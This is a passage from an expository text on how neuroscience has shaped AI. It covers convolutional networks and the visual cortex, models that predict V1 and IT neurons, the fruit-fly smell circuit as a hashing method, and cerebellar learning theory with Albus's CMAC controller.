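where x is the input image, y(i, j) is the output at row i and column j, and u and v each run from −2 to 2. As before, b is a constant and f is a fixed function. The weights w(u, v) don't depend on i or j. The set of outputs from one filter is called a feature map.

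Suppose the image has 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, and the map has the same size. The number of weights, leaving out b, depends on how an engineer connects the two:

| Connections | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit receives every pixel | 784 × 784 | 614,656 |
| Every unit receives a 5 by 5 patch, with its own weights | 784 × 25 | 19,600 |
| Every unit receives a 5 by 5 patch, and all share one filter | 5 × 5 | 25 |

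Restricting each unit to a patch reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 31, and sharing the filter reduces it by a further 784 times. Real networks use dozens or hundreds of filters per layer, but the ratios are the same for each. With fewer weights to set, a network needs fewer examples. Sharing also means that if a digit moves three pixels to the right, the filter's response to it moves by the same amount in the map, so the network doesn't have to relearn the shape in every position. This is an inductive bias, a property of the architecture, present before training, that makes some patterns easier to learn.

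In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), the Harvard neuroscientist Samuel Gershman argues that this bias did not come from biology. Sharing weights makes every unit in a feature map a shifted copy of the others, but he points out that Hubel and Wiesel's recordings contradicted that assumption from the start. Their 1959 paper describes some simple cells with long, narrow centres and broad flanks, some with lopsided flanks, and some with only two regions side by side. The receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle, a large spread given that the zone of sharpest human vision covers about 1 degree. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that receptive fields get larger with distance from the centre of gaze. Fukushima left out other properties, including sensitivity to motion and the preference of many cells for one eye. In the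 1959 study, 36 of 45 cells responded to only one eye.

The variety of shapes is the weaker part of this objection. A convolutional layer has many filters, so it can offer long, lopsided and two-part receptive fields at every position. The growth in size is harder to accommodate, because a cell that covers the outer part of the view is then not a shifted copy of one that covers the middle. Brains also have no known way to hold synapses in distant patches of cortex at exactly equal strengths. But cells that learn separately could still end up with similar filters, because edges occur all over the visual world. In simulations, sideways connections and a simple local learning rule bring separate filters close to agreement.

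Even if Gershman is right, much of the architecture came from the visual cortex, including small receptive fields, the alternation of selective and pooling layers, and the growth of receptive fields from one stage to the next. Lecture slides from Stanford list the operations that modellers took from V1 as filtering, thresholding, pooling and normalising (scaling a response by the activity of its neighbours). In the count above, the factor of 31 comes from biology, and the factor of 784 comes from a simplification that the recordings contradict. The convolutional network therefore copies the visual cortex's computation in outline, but engineers added the feature that reduces the count most.

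### The other 85 percent of V1

By the end of the twentieth century, textbooks had a standard account of V1 in which a neuron applies a filter to the image, a threshold removes weak responses, and the activity of neighbouring neurons scales down the result. Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued in the early 2000s that this account covered only a small part of what V1 does. They estimated the size of that part by multiplying the share of V1 cells that experimenters had studied adequately by the share of those cells' responses that models could predict.

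Olshausen's slides for a talk on the work, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, describe how experimenters miss cells. An electrode picks up neurons with large spikes more easily than those with small ones, and he thought this bias hid 5 to 10 percent of the population. Experimenters also tended to pass over cells that didn't respond to their stimuli, which he estimated at another 5 to 10 percent. He expected the largest loss, 50 to 60 percent, to come from neurons that rarely fire.

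That last figure is based on an argument about energy. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the average firing rate in the cortex must be low. If firing rates follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the share of cells that fire faster than a threshold θ is e^(−θ/m). With a mean of 1 spike per second, an experimenter who overlooks cells below 0.8 spikes per second misses 55 percent of them. The remaining cells average 1.8 spikes per second, so the recordings also make V1 look more active than it is.

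Olshausen allowed for overlap among the missed groups and put the share of cells adequately studied at 40 percent, which he called generous. Models of those cells explained perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the variance in their responses to natural scenes. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.35 gives 0.14, which leaves roughly 85 percent unexplained. This estimate is rough because it counts every unrecorded cell as completely unexplained, although some probably behave like the recorded ones, and because the percentages of missed cells are informed guesses.

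Olshausen's other objections don't depend on the arithmetic. Experimenters can't try every stimulus, since even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions. He also asked whether "simple" and "complex" cells are real categories or a result of probing neurons with bars of light. In one sample of 122 cells, adding a textured background outside the receptive field reduced responses by an average of 34 percent. The relay supplies less than 5 percent of the excitatory input to the layer of V1 that receives its signals. Most of the rest comes from other cortical neurons, and a standard convolutional network, in which signals travel only forwards, has no equivalent of that input.

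### Fitting models to thousands of neurons

Two decades later, the figures are considerably better, mainly because microscopes can now record thousands of neurons at once. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, recorded 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice, each of which saw between about 32,000 and 53,000 natural images. They trained small convolutional networks to predict the responses and tested them on 500 other images, each shown ten times. The repeats matter because a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same image, and a model given only the image cannot predict that variation. The variance in responses that is consistent across repeats is called explainable variance.

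The best model explained 73 percent of it. A single filter followed by a threshold, close to the textbook account, explained 31 percent. In a set of 166 neurons from two monkeys, the team's model explained 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for the best earlier model.

These percentages apply only to reliable neurons, and Du and colleagues excluded about half of the mouse cells because their responses to repeated images were too inconsistent. Repeating Olshausen's arithmetic with the new figures gives about 36 percent for mice (the 49 percent of neurons that remained times 73 percent) and about 22 percent for monkeys (his old sampling figure of 40 percent times the new 56 percent). The comparison is loose, because explainable variance is a more lenient measure than total variance, but it suggests that most of V1's activity is still unexplained.

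The textbook account has survived in one respect. Two convolutional layers were enough for nearly all of the accuracy, and the first needed only 16 filters. Many of these resemble Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, while others have a centre and a surround, as in the retina. The cells differ in the second layer. When Du and colleagues fitted a separate small model to each neuron, a mouse cell needed 32 second-layer filters on average and a monkey cell only seven. The models also contradict the idea that tolerance to changes in the image builds up gradually, because the ability to respond alike to different samples of one texture came mainly from the final pooling step.

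Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, modelled responses to video across several visual areas. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice and trained a shared network on around 66,000 neurons from eight of the mice. The network received the video along with the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed. To model a new mouse, they kept the shared core fixed and trained only the parts specific to that animal. With less than 30 minutes of recordings, this matched the accuracy that a network trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour to reach. The models had learned only from natural video, yet they also predicted responses to moving dots, drifting stripes and noise patterns, which is harder than predicting responses to more natural video.

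The team applied the method to MICrONS, a dataset published in 2025 that combines recordings from more than 70,000 neurons with an electron-microscope reconstruction of the same tissue. The median noise-corrected correlation between predicted and actual responses ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across recording sessions. Squaring these figures gives roughly 34 to 58 percent of explainable variance. The model learns from activity and doesn't use the measured connections, unlike the fly model of Lappalainen and colleagues. Other MICrONS studies then used the model to predict which neurons connect.

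More recordings seem likely to improve such models, but larger networks may not. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) assembled recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice and trained transformer-based models with 1 million to 300 million parameters. Accuracy stopped improving much beyond 80 million parameters but kept rising with more recording sessions. The 80-million-parameter model beat the winners of two public competitions on the main tests, with correlations of 0.37 against 0.33 in one and 0.33 against 0.29 in the other. These scores look much lower than those of Wang and colleagues because they compare predictions with single, noisy responses. The largest model reached 0.30 when given the activity of 256 other neurons and no video, and adding the video raised that to 0.37. A neuron's neighbours therefore carry much of the information needed to predict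 its activity, which fits Olshausen's complaint about studying cells one at a time.

Willeke and colleagues concede that large transformers are hard to interpret. Replacing a mouse's neurons with 80 million fitted parameters produces a useful substitute for experiments but doesn't identify which computation an engineer should copy. The small models of Du and colleagues are more helpful for finding that computation, though a little less accurate than larger ones.

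### A fixed V1 at the front of a network

Some engineers have put the textbook account of V1 to direct use. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first stage of standard convolutional networks with a fixed model of monkey V1, and called the result VOneNet. Its filters are patches of stripes that fade towards the edges, with sizes and orientations drawn from published recordings. Units modelled on simple cells set negative results to zero. Units modelled on complex cells combine two filters, a and b, whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

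c = √(a² + b²)

When a striped pattern slides across the receptive field, a varies roughly as cos φ and b as sin φ, where φ is the position of the stripes. Since cos² φ + sin² φ = 1, the output c barely changes, as a complex cell keeps responding when the bar moves. Finally, the front end adds random variation like that of real neurons. Training adjusts only the later layers.

The main benefit was resistance to adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image calculated to make a network misclassify it. On a benchmark that mixes such attacks with ordinary damage such as blur and noise, the V1 front end raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, by about 18 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from better accuracy on the attacked images, partly because of the added randomness. A partial description of V1 was therefore enough to make the network harder to fool, but accuracy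 on undamaged photographs fell by about four points.

### Better at recognising objects, worse at predicting neurons

Beyond V1, the pathway for recognising objects runs through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, where many neurons respond to whole objects such as faces. Around 2013 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to classify objects also predicted the responses of IT neurons in monkeys, although nobody had fitted the networks' filters to neural data. Networks that classified objects better tended to predict these responses better. If that trend had continued, progress in AI would have produced better models of the brain as a by-product.

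More accurate networks matched the brain better for only a few years, according to Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. They used data from Brain-Score, a public ranking of models. Brain-Score measures a network's alignment with a brain area by showing the network images that monkeys have also seen, fitting a linear formula that predicts each recorded neuron's response from the network's units, and testing the formula on other images. Alignment rose with accuracy until networks classified about 70 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly and explained about half of the variance in IT. Among more accurate networks, the best alignment scores fell. The model at the turning point, VOneGRCNN-52e-full, is a convolutional network with feedback-like loops and, as its name indicates, a relative of VOneNet.

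Linsley and colleagues then tested several hundred networks on recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. About 30 percent of the networks recognised objects as accurately as people, and four did better. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people, predicted IT activity no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Up to the turning point, alignment rose with accuracy and the amount of training data. Beyond it, none of architecture, size or training data explained which networks aligned better.

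A third comparison, based on an online game called ClickMe, suggests a reason. Players highlighted the parts of a picture that identify the object, and the team compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match, from a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, captured about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less well because they also used clues such as background textures and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the same parts of the image as people, a method they call harmonisation, alignment with IT improved. This makes it less likely that artificial networks are the wrong kind of model.

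How far alignment falls is less certain than the fact that it stops rising. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Their results fit a curve of the form

S = E − A · X^(−α)

where S is alignment, X is the amount of training data, computation or parameters, and A and α are constants. As X grows, S approaches the ceiling E and never falls. Extra data raised alignment more than extra parameters did, but every type of recording showed a plateau.

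Some of what remains unexplained may depend on feedback. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, found that feedforward networks, which have no loops, explained about half of the variance in the first moments of IT's response. The networks explained less than 20 percent between 150 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared. For many images that are hard to recognise, the object's identity could be read from IT's activity only in this later period. By then, the neurons had had time to exchange signals with one another, a process that feedforward networks can't reproduce.

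### Networks that resemble cortex before training

In November 2025 Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University published a result that seems to favour architecture over training. According to SciTechDaily, they built dozens of untrained transformers, convolutional networks and fully connected networks (in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer). They compared the networks' responses to pictures of objects, people and animals with brain activity in humans and other primates. Adding units made the convolutional networks' responses more like activity in the cortex, but made little difference to the other two kinds. Some of the untrained convolutional networks rivalled networks trained on millions of images.

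Predictions from untrained networks still involve some learning, however. Researchers usually fit a formula that maps the network's units to the brain's responses, and the fitting can select whichever random filters happen to be useful. The result shows that small receptive fields, shared filters and pooling produce a good set of features for predicting visual cortex, but an untrained network still can't name what is in a picture.

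Two other projects offer similar evidence. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, a workshop paper, reports that an evolutionary search found convolutional architectures that, with random weights, aligned with the brain better than trained classifiers did. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares networks with human V1. The untrained network identified 10 percent of test images, no better than guessing among ten categories, while a network trained by backpropagation identified 75 percent. The untrained network still matched V1 better, but its correlation with the brain data was only 0.053, too low for the result to reveal much about how V1 works.

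Other evidence suggests a larger role for training. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared networks with human IT and found that trained networks explained 57 percent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, a brain-imaging study of two-month-olds, takes a middle position, treating an untrained architecture as a useful starting bias and training as an important further advantage.

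The results of Gokce and colleagues help explain the disagreement. Architecture mattered most when networks had seen few images. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with loops modelled on the visual cortex, aligned well after very little training, while transformers lagged. With more training the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. A convolutional design thus helps a network align well with less training, but networks without one can catch up given enough data.

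### Testing the match in reverse

The alignment scores so far measure only how well a network predicts the brain. A network can do well on such a test even if most of it has no counterpart in the brain. For example, if a neuron's response equals the sum of two units' outputs, a formula that adds those outputs and ignores the network's 998 unrelated units predicts the neuron perfectly.

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto therefore asked whether neurons could be used to predict the activity of the network's units. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the experiment, which was published in March 2026. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces and chairs, against varied backgrounds, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other stylised versions. Using recordings from macaque IT, they fitted formulas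 that predicted neurons from units and units from neurons. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), a later study that uses the same two measures, explains the calculation. A regression predicts each unit's activity from the recorded neurons, and the unit's score is the squared correlation between predicted and actual activity on images not used in the fit, corrected for noise in the recordings. The average over units is the reverse score, and the forward score is the average over neurons when they are predicted from the units.

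Muzellec and Kar (2025) report in *Reverse Predictivity* that the two scores differed. Networks that explained about 50 percent of the variance in IT often contained units that IT activity couldn't predict. The electrodes may have sampled too few neurons, so the researchers also predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, and found that the scores were about equal in both directions. This makes it unlikely that sampling explains the whole gap, although a network layer can contain far more units than the number of neurons anyone can record.

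The mismatch also affects behaviour. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that the units that neurons predicted best were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. The worst-predicted units may still help a network classify photographs, but apparently in ways that primates don't share. The same laboratory has found a more specific mismatch. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that IT represents an object's position in a way that matches where an observer perceives it, whereas current networks do not.

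### Whether the three results conflict

The results from Linsley's, Kazemian's and Muzellec's teams can all be true. A convolutional network has features that resemble those of visual cortex even before training. Training on objects improves the match for a while. Further training then rewards any clue that helps with classification, including ones primates don't use, so the match stops improving or gets worse. A trained network would also contain many units with no counterpart in the brain, as the York team found.

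Bonner argues that starting with the right blueprint could speed up learning in AI, and the good early performance of CORnet-S offers some support. But Kazemian's comparison measured only how closely networks resemble cortex, not how quickly they learn. The York result also raises a doubt about that resemblance. A very wide untrained network contains a huge variety of random filters, and a formula fitted in the forward direction can pick out the few that suit each neuron. Running the reverse test on those networks would show whether the rest of their units resemble anything in the brain.

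A network's learning method may matter as much as the amount it learns. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes a network that learns from videos one layer at a time, instead of sending errors back from the output. Each stage best explained its corresponding brain area when the size and duration of the training videos suited the area's receptive fields. A single network with suitably scaled pooling came close to the best score in all three areas tested.

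Training on brain recordings improves alignment more directly. Gokce and colleagues took networks that could already classify images and trained them further on both classification and neural recordings. Alignment generally kept rising as they added recordings, with no sign of a plateau, though one particularly noisy dataset made it slightly worse. Collecting good recordings now looks more likely than training a larger image classifier to produce a more faithful copy of the visual cortex.

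## The cerebellum and the fly's smell circuit

Engineers have also copied a circuit design found in both the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain that learns which smells matter. Both structures work on signals that other neurons have already processed, so they aren't early sensory circuits. Neither is an obvious place to look for reasoning or planning.

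In both the cerebellum and the fly's smell circuit, a small set of input fibres spreads onto a much larger set of cells. Each of these cells samples only a few inputs, and inhibition keeps most of them silent at any moment. Output neurons receive signals from the active cells through synapses that change with experience. Luo calls the spreading step dimensionality expansion, according to Stanford HAI's *Modeling AI on the Language of Brain Circuits and Architecture* (2021). *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* notes that the hippocampus and a relay in the hearing pathway have similar layers.

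### Why more cells and less activity help

A neuron that only adds up weighted inputs can't make some simple distinctions. For example, it can't respond to input A alone and to input B alone but not to both together. Each weight would have to exceed the neuron's threshold, which is positive, so their sum would exceed it too. An extra cell that fires only when A and B are both present solves the problem. With weights of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for the extra cell, the total is 1 for either input alone and 0 for both together. An expansion layer provides many such combination cells in advance, so learning only has to adjust the final set of weights.

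Sparse activity makes similar inputs easier to tell apart, while nearly identical inputs keep nearly the same code. In a simple model, each cell in the large layer samples four fibres and fires only if all four are active. If a fraction *f* of the fibres active for one input are also active for another, a cell that fires for the first input has a chance of about *f*⁴ of firing for the second. Inputs that share 98 percent of their active fibres therefore share about 92 percent of their active cells. Inputs that share 80 percent of their active fibres share about 41 percent of their active cells, and those that share 50 percent share about 6 percent.

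This only works with many cells. If half the fibres are active, one cell in 16 fires. A layer of 50 cells would then have about three active, which is too few for a reliable code, while a layer of 2,000 would have about 125.

Sparse codes also protect old memories. Each input activates only a few cells, so changing those cells' synapses barely affects memories of other inputs. In *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (2021), a fly-like network learned new classes of images without forgetting the old ones, but only if it had both sparse codes and a rule that froze most of its synapses.

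### How a fly labels a smell

A fly has about 50 types of smell receptor, each sensitive to different chemicals, so a smell enters the brain as a list of about 50 firing rates. *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) describes how the brain turns this list into a "tag" for the smell. Inhibition first scales the rates so that their average is about the same for a faint smell as for a strong one. Projection neurons then pass the scaled rates to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, and each Kenyon cell adds up the rates from about six projection neurons. A single inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5 percent of Kenyon cells, and the 100 or so that remain active are the tag.

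Two random tags of this size would share only about five cells. If a fly receives sugar along with a smell, the synapses from that smell's tag change, and the fly later approaches any smell with a similar tag.

A miniature version has four input channels and six cells, and each cell adds a different pair of channels. The two most active cells, shown in bold, form the tag.

| Cell adds channels | Smell P (5, 4, 1, 0) | Smell Q (5, 3, 2, 0) | Smell R (0, 1, 4, 5) |
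|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **9** | **8** | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | **6** | **7** | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 3 | **6** |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | **9** |

P and Q are similar and get the same tag, while R gets one with no cells in common.

### From smells to search

Dasgupta and colleagues recognised this as a solution to a standard computing problem, finding the items in a large collection that most resemble a given one. Programs often use locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each item a short code, or hash, so that similar items tend to get similar codes. The conventional method multiplies an item's *d* numbers by random numbers drawn from a bell curve, adds up the products, and repeats this *k* times to get a code of *k* numbers. The fly's method goes like this:

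1. Subtract the item's average from each of its numbers.
2. Create *m* cells, with *m* much larger than *d*, and let each add up a small random selection of the numbers.
3. Keep the identities of the *k* cells with the largest totals and discard the rest.

Adding a few numbers takes little computation. For an item with five numbers, three conventional projections take 30 operations (five multiplications and five additions each). The same 30 operations are enough for 15 fly cells that add two numbers each.

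The team tested both methods on two sets of images and one set of word representations, each with 10,000 items. For 1,000 queries, they checked how well each method recovered the 200 most similar items. With four active cells and the same amount of arithmetic, choosing the most active cells gave a precision of 32.4 percent on one image set, compared with 17.7 percent for choosing cells at random, which is equivalent to the conventional method. A larger fly network did better still, scoring 44.8 percent on handwritten digits, compared with 16.0 percent for conventional hashing. The advantage shrank as the codes got longer.

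*A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (Senge, 2026) reproduced this pattern but found that the larger network's advantage depended on doing far more arithmetic. For 784-pixel images of digits, that network needed about 615,000 additions per image, while the conventional method needed about 6,300 operations, a 98-fold difference. When Senge gave the conventional method the same amount of arithmetic, it retrieved better on every dataset. The fly's method gets more out of each active cell, which could be valuable on neuromorphic chips if their energy use depends on activity, but Senge did not test that.

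The 2017 algorithm used random connections because nobody had yet mapped the complete wiring. Senge replaced them with measured connections from four fly connectomes, covering seven brain hemispheres. The control was a degree-preserving rewire, which shuffles the connections but keeps each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. Across 168 comparisons, retrieval was typically slightly worse with the real wiring than with the rewired versions, with a median difference of −1.6 percent.

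The real wiring is also uneven. Some input channels reach about 17 times as many Kenyon cells as others, and the pattern is similar in all four animals. Evening out the wiring improved retrieval by about 4 to 6 percent. The unevenness may help the fly otherwise, perhaps by giving more cells to food smells. For similarity search, though, an engineer needs only the computation and can ignore the connectome.

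### Word codes and fine-tuning

In *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?*, Liang, Ryali and colleagues (2021) applied the design to language. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, chosen so that words with related meanings have similar lists. They trained the network on a large collection of web text, using a sliding window of 11 words. The input had one block for the middle word and another for its neighbours, each with a 20,000-word vocabulary. For each window, whichever of the 400 artificial Kenyon cells received the strongest input shifted its weights towards the words present, with rare words counting for more. After training, the cells that a word activated most served as its code.

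The network's codes could distinguish a bank that holds money from the bank of a river. The network scored 57.7 percent on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing scores 50 percent. BERT, an early transformer, scored 61.2 percent, and GloVe, an older method, scored 54.9 percent. The network trailed GloVe on all six tests of word similarity when GloVe used its full-length codes. It scored 77.1 percent at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 90.8 percent for BERT.

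Its advantage was that it took less computation to train. Training took a couple of hours on three graphics chips, whereas BERT's smaller version took four days on 16 specialised chips, although BERT also trained on far more text. Unlike the fly's circuit, the network learned its input weights and had no expansion, since its 40,000 inputs converged on 400 cells. The method is now mainly of historical interest because language models developed from transformers instead. *Comply* (2025) builds on this work with a fly-inspired method for learning sentences.

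More recent work adds fly-like parts to large pretrained models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adapt such models, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. *FlyLoRA* (Zou, Zang and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop different tasks from interfering with one another. It freezes the first matrix as a sparse random projection and uses only its strongest outputs, as *NeuroLoRA* (2026) explains. That matrix compresses its input, so *FlyLoRA* also lacks the fly circuit's expansion. *NeuroLoRA* criticises the design for copying the fly's fixed connections without its chemical modulation, and adds a gate that responds to context.

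Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, did keep the expansion. Their system, FlyGCL, spreads a trained model's internal activity onto a larger random layer and uses the result to choose which of several small add-on modules handles each input. On four sets of robot-manipulation tasks, it succeeded 79 to 95 percent of the time, about 50 to 59 percentage points better than the best rival that didn't store and replay old examples.

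It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the expansion. In a simulated smell circuit where every version had the same expansion layer, adding the modules and letting them learn at several speeds raised average accuracy from 28.9 to 43.2 percent.

### The cerebellum as a learning machine

The cerebellum has the same design on a much larger scale. About 250 million mossy fibres carry signals into the human cerebellum, where they connect to some 50 billion granule cells, more than all the other neurons in the brain combined. Each granule cell receives four or five inputs. Golgi cells inhibit the granule cells, keeping their activity low. The figures come from *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues, 2020).

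Granule cells' fibres, called parallel fibres, excite Purkinje cells, the only output neurons of the cerebellum's outer layer. In the standard description, each adult Purkinje cell also receives one climbing fibre, which makes about 300 synapses on it. *Complex Spike Wars* explains that all climbing fibres come from the inferior olive, a structure at the base of the brain.

David Marr, who later devised the three levels of analysis, proposed in 1969 that the climbing fibre teaches the Purkinje cell which patterns of granule-cell activity to respond to. James Albus, an American engineer, published a similar theory in 1971. The combination is known as the Marr-Albus theory. Between the two, the Japanese physiologist Masao Ito proposed a version of his own. All three placed learning at the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells, but they disagreed about much else:

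| | Marr (1969) | Ito (1970) | Albus (1971) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of the cerebellum | Recognising patterns | Controlling movement | Recognising patterns |
| Climbing fibre carries | The correct answer | The error | A triggering stimulus, such as a puff of air |
| Effect on active synapses | Strengthens them | Weakens them | Weakens them |
| Expansion into sparse codes | Yes | Not discussed | Yes |

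In 1982 Ito's group found that the synapses do weaken when parallel fibres and the climbing fibre are active together, so Marr had the direction wrong. Later experiments showed that the synapses strengthen when parallel fibres are active alone.

Kawato and colleagues show that these two effects amount to a standard learning rule. Let the Purkinje cell's output be y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the activity of parallel fibre *i* and wᵢ is the strength of its synapse. Purkinje cells inhibit the neurons they contact, so their contribution to the movement is −y. If the desired contribution is *t*, the error is t + y. Reducing the square of this error means changing each synapse by

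Δwᵢ = −2ε · (t + y) · xᵢ

where ε is a small positive number. If the climbing fibre signals the error by firing above or below its resting rate, this becomes

Δwᵢ = −2ε · (CF − CF₀) · xᵢ

where CF is its firing rate and CF₀ its resting rate, about one spike per second. Engineers know this as the Widrow-Hoff rule.

A rabbit learning to blink is an example of this rule. An experimenter repeatedly plays a tone just before a puff of air hits the eye. The puff makes the climbing fibre fire, which weakens the parallel-fibre synapses that the tone had activated. Eventually the tone makes the Purkinje cell go quiet, which releases the neurons that close the eyelid, and the rabbit blinks before the puff arrives. These synapses weaken most when the climbing fibre fires roughly 100 milliseconds after the parallel fibres, which suits the task because error signals always arrive after a delay.

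The rule trains only one layer, so the brain doesn't need to pass errors backwards through the granule cells. According to Kawato and colleagues, this is why there have to be so many granule cells. Errors can't shape this middle layer, so it must have enough different combinations from the start.

An experiment on mice supports a role for expansion in learning. *GluA4 facilitates cerebellar expansion coding and enables associative memory formation* studied mice lacking a receptor that granule cells need to respond strongly to their inputs. The mice walked fairly normally but failed to learn the blink. In a computer model, the same defect made the granule cells worse at separating patterns.

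The climbing fibre's signal is less settled. The learning rule depends on the size of the error, but physiologists long described the fibre's effect as all or nothing. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* disputes that description, and Kawato and colleagues cite evidence that the number of spikes in each burst affects learning. *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites* reports that some adult Purkinje cells in mice receive several climbing fibres, and that this may be more common in humans.

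### Albus's robot controller

In 1975 Albus turned the theory into a program for controlling robot arms, the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller, or CMAC. Suppose it has to learn the force a motor must apply at each angle of a joint. CMAC covers the range of angles with several overlapping sets of intervals. With four sets of 20-degree intervals, each set shifted by 5 degrees from the last, every angle falls into four intervals, one from each set. Each interval has one adjustable weight, and the output is the sum of the weights of those four intervals.

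To learn, the program divides the error equally among those four weights. If the output is 2 everywhere and should be 6 at 50 degrees, each active weight rises by 1, and the output at 50 degrees becomes 6. At 55 degrees, which shares three of the four intervals, the output becomes 5. At 60 degrees, which shares two, it becomes 4, and at 70 degrees, which shares none, it stays at 2. What the robot learns at one position therefore carries over to similar positions without changing the output at distant ones.

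This learning is fast because each step changes only a few numbers. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers used CMAC to control real robot arms as the arms moved. The same scheme, called tile coding, became a standard tool in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. However, the number of intervals multiplies with every added joint or sensor. To save memory, Albus let distant combinations share it at random, which causes some interference.

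CMAC keeps the sparse activity, the single trainable layer and the error-driven rule, and leaves out nearly all of the cerebellum's other features. It copies the computation Albus thought the circuit performed, and it works whether or not he was right about the cerebellum.

### What wiring data changed

The Marr-Albus theory assumed that granule cells receive random inputs, which gives the greatest variety of combinations. Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation* by mapping part of a mouse's cerebellum with an electron microscope. They found selective, redundant connections, with granule cells sharing inputs more often than they would by chance. In their simulations, the redundancy made the circuit more resistant to noise and barely reduced its capacity to store patterns. Senge's retrieval scores for the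 fly might not capture this kind of benefit.

Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, found the opposite in another part of the mouse cerebellum, where granule cells shared inputs less often than expected by chance. The difference in region may explain the conflict. The 2026 study also had only 53 complete granule cells, so its result needs confirmation in a larger volume. Both studies contradict random wiring, but they don't agree on an alternative. The basic expansion still holds, and the granule cells in the 2026 sample had four inputs on average.

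Sparse activity is more disputed. Several imaging studies found large fractions of granule cells active at once. Kawato and colleagues reply that the cameras were too slow to settle the matter. If half the cells are active during a frame lasting a thirtieth of a second, as few as 1.5 percent might be active in any one millisecond. That figure is a minimum because it assumes that each cell fires only once per frame. Kawato and colleagues also point out that much of the contrary evidence comes from anaesthetised animals and from evolutionarily older parts of the cerebellum.

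### What the cerebellum is for

A good account of the cerebellum's repeated circuit produced a reusable component but didn't settle what the whole region does. The cerebellum looks like an ideal template because it has few cell types and the same small circuit repeats throughout, so learning how one piece works helps explain the others. *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding* gives its simple three-layer structure as a reason for studying it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a simulation of the cerebellum as evidence that the same approach would work for the rest of the brain.

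The leading idea about movement, proposed by Ito, is that the cerebellum learns internal models of the body. A forward model takes a copy of a motor command and predicts the resulting movement. An inverse model takes a desired movement and works out the command. Fast movements need something like this because sensory feedback arrives too late to guide them. The evidence is strongest for eye movements and for conditioned responses such as blinking, where researchers can trace the error signal. Kawato and colleagues consider the original theories inadequate for whole-body movement and for cognition.

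Parts of the cerebellum exchange signals with association cortex, and damage to them can impair planning and language. The neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann has proposed that the cerebellum performs the same computation for thought as for movement, but on different inputs. Kawato and colleagues doubt that a single theory can cover such varied inputs and outputs. Using Marr's own levels of analysis, they argue that uniform hardware doesn't imply a uniform algorithm or purpose. They suggest that the newer parts of the cerebellum contain many internal models, arranged in a hierarchy and trained partly by reward.

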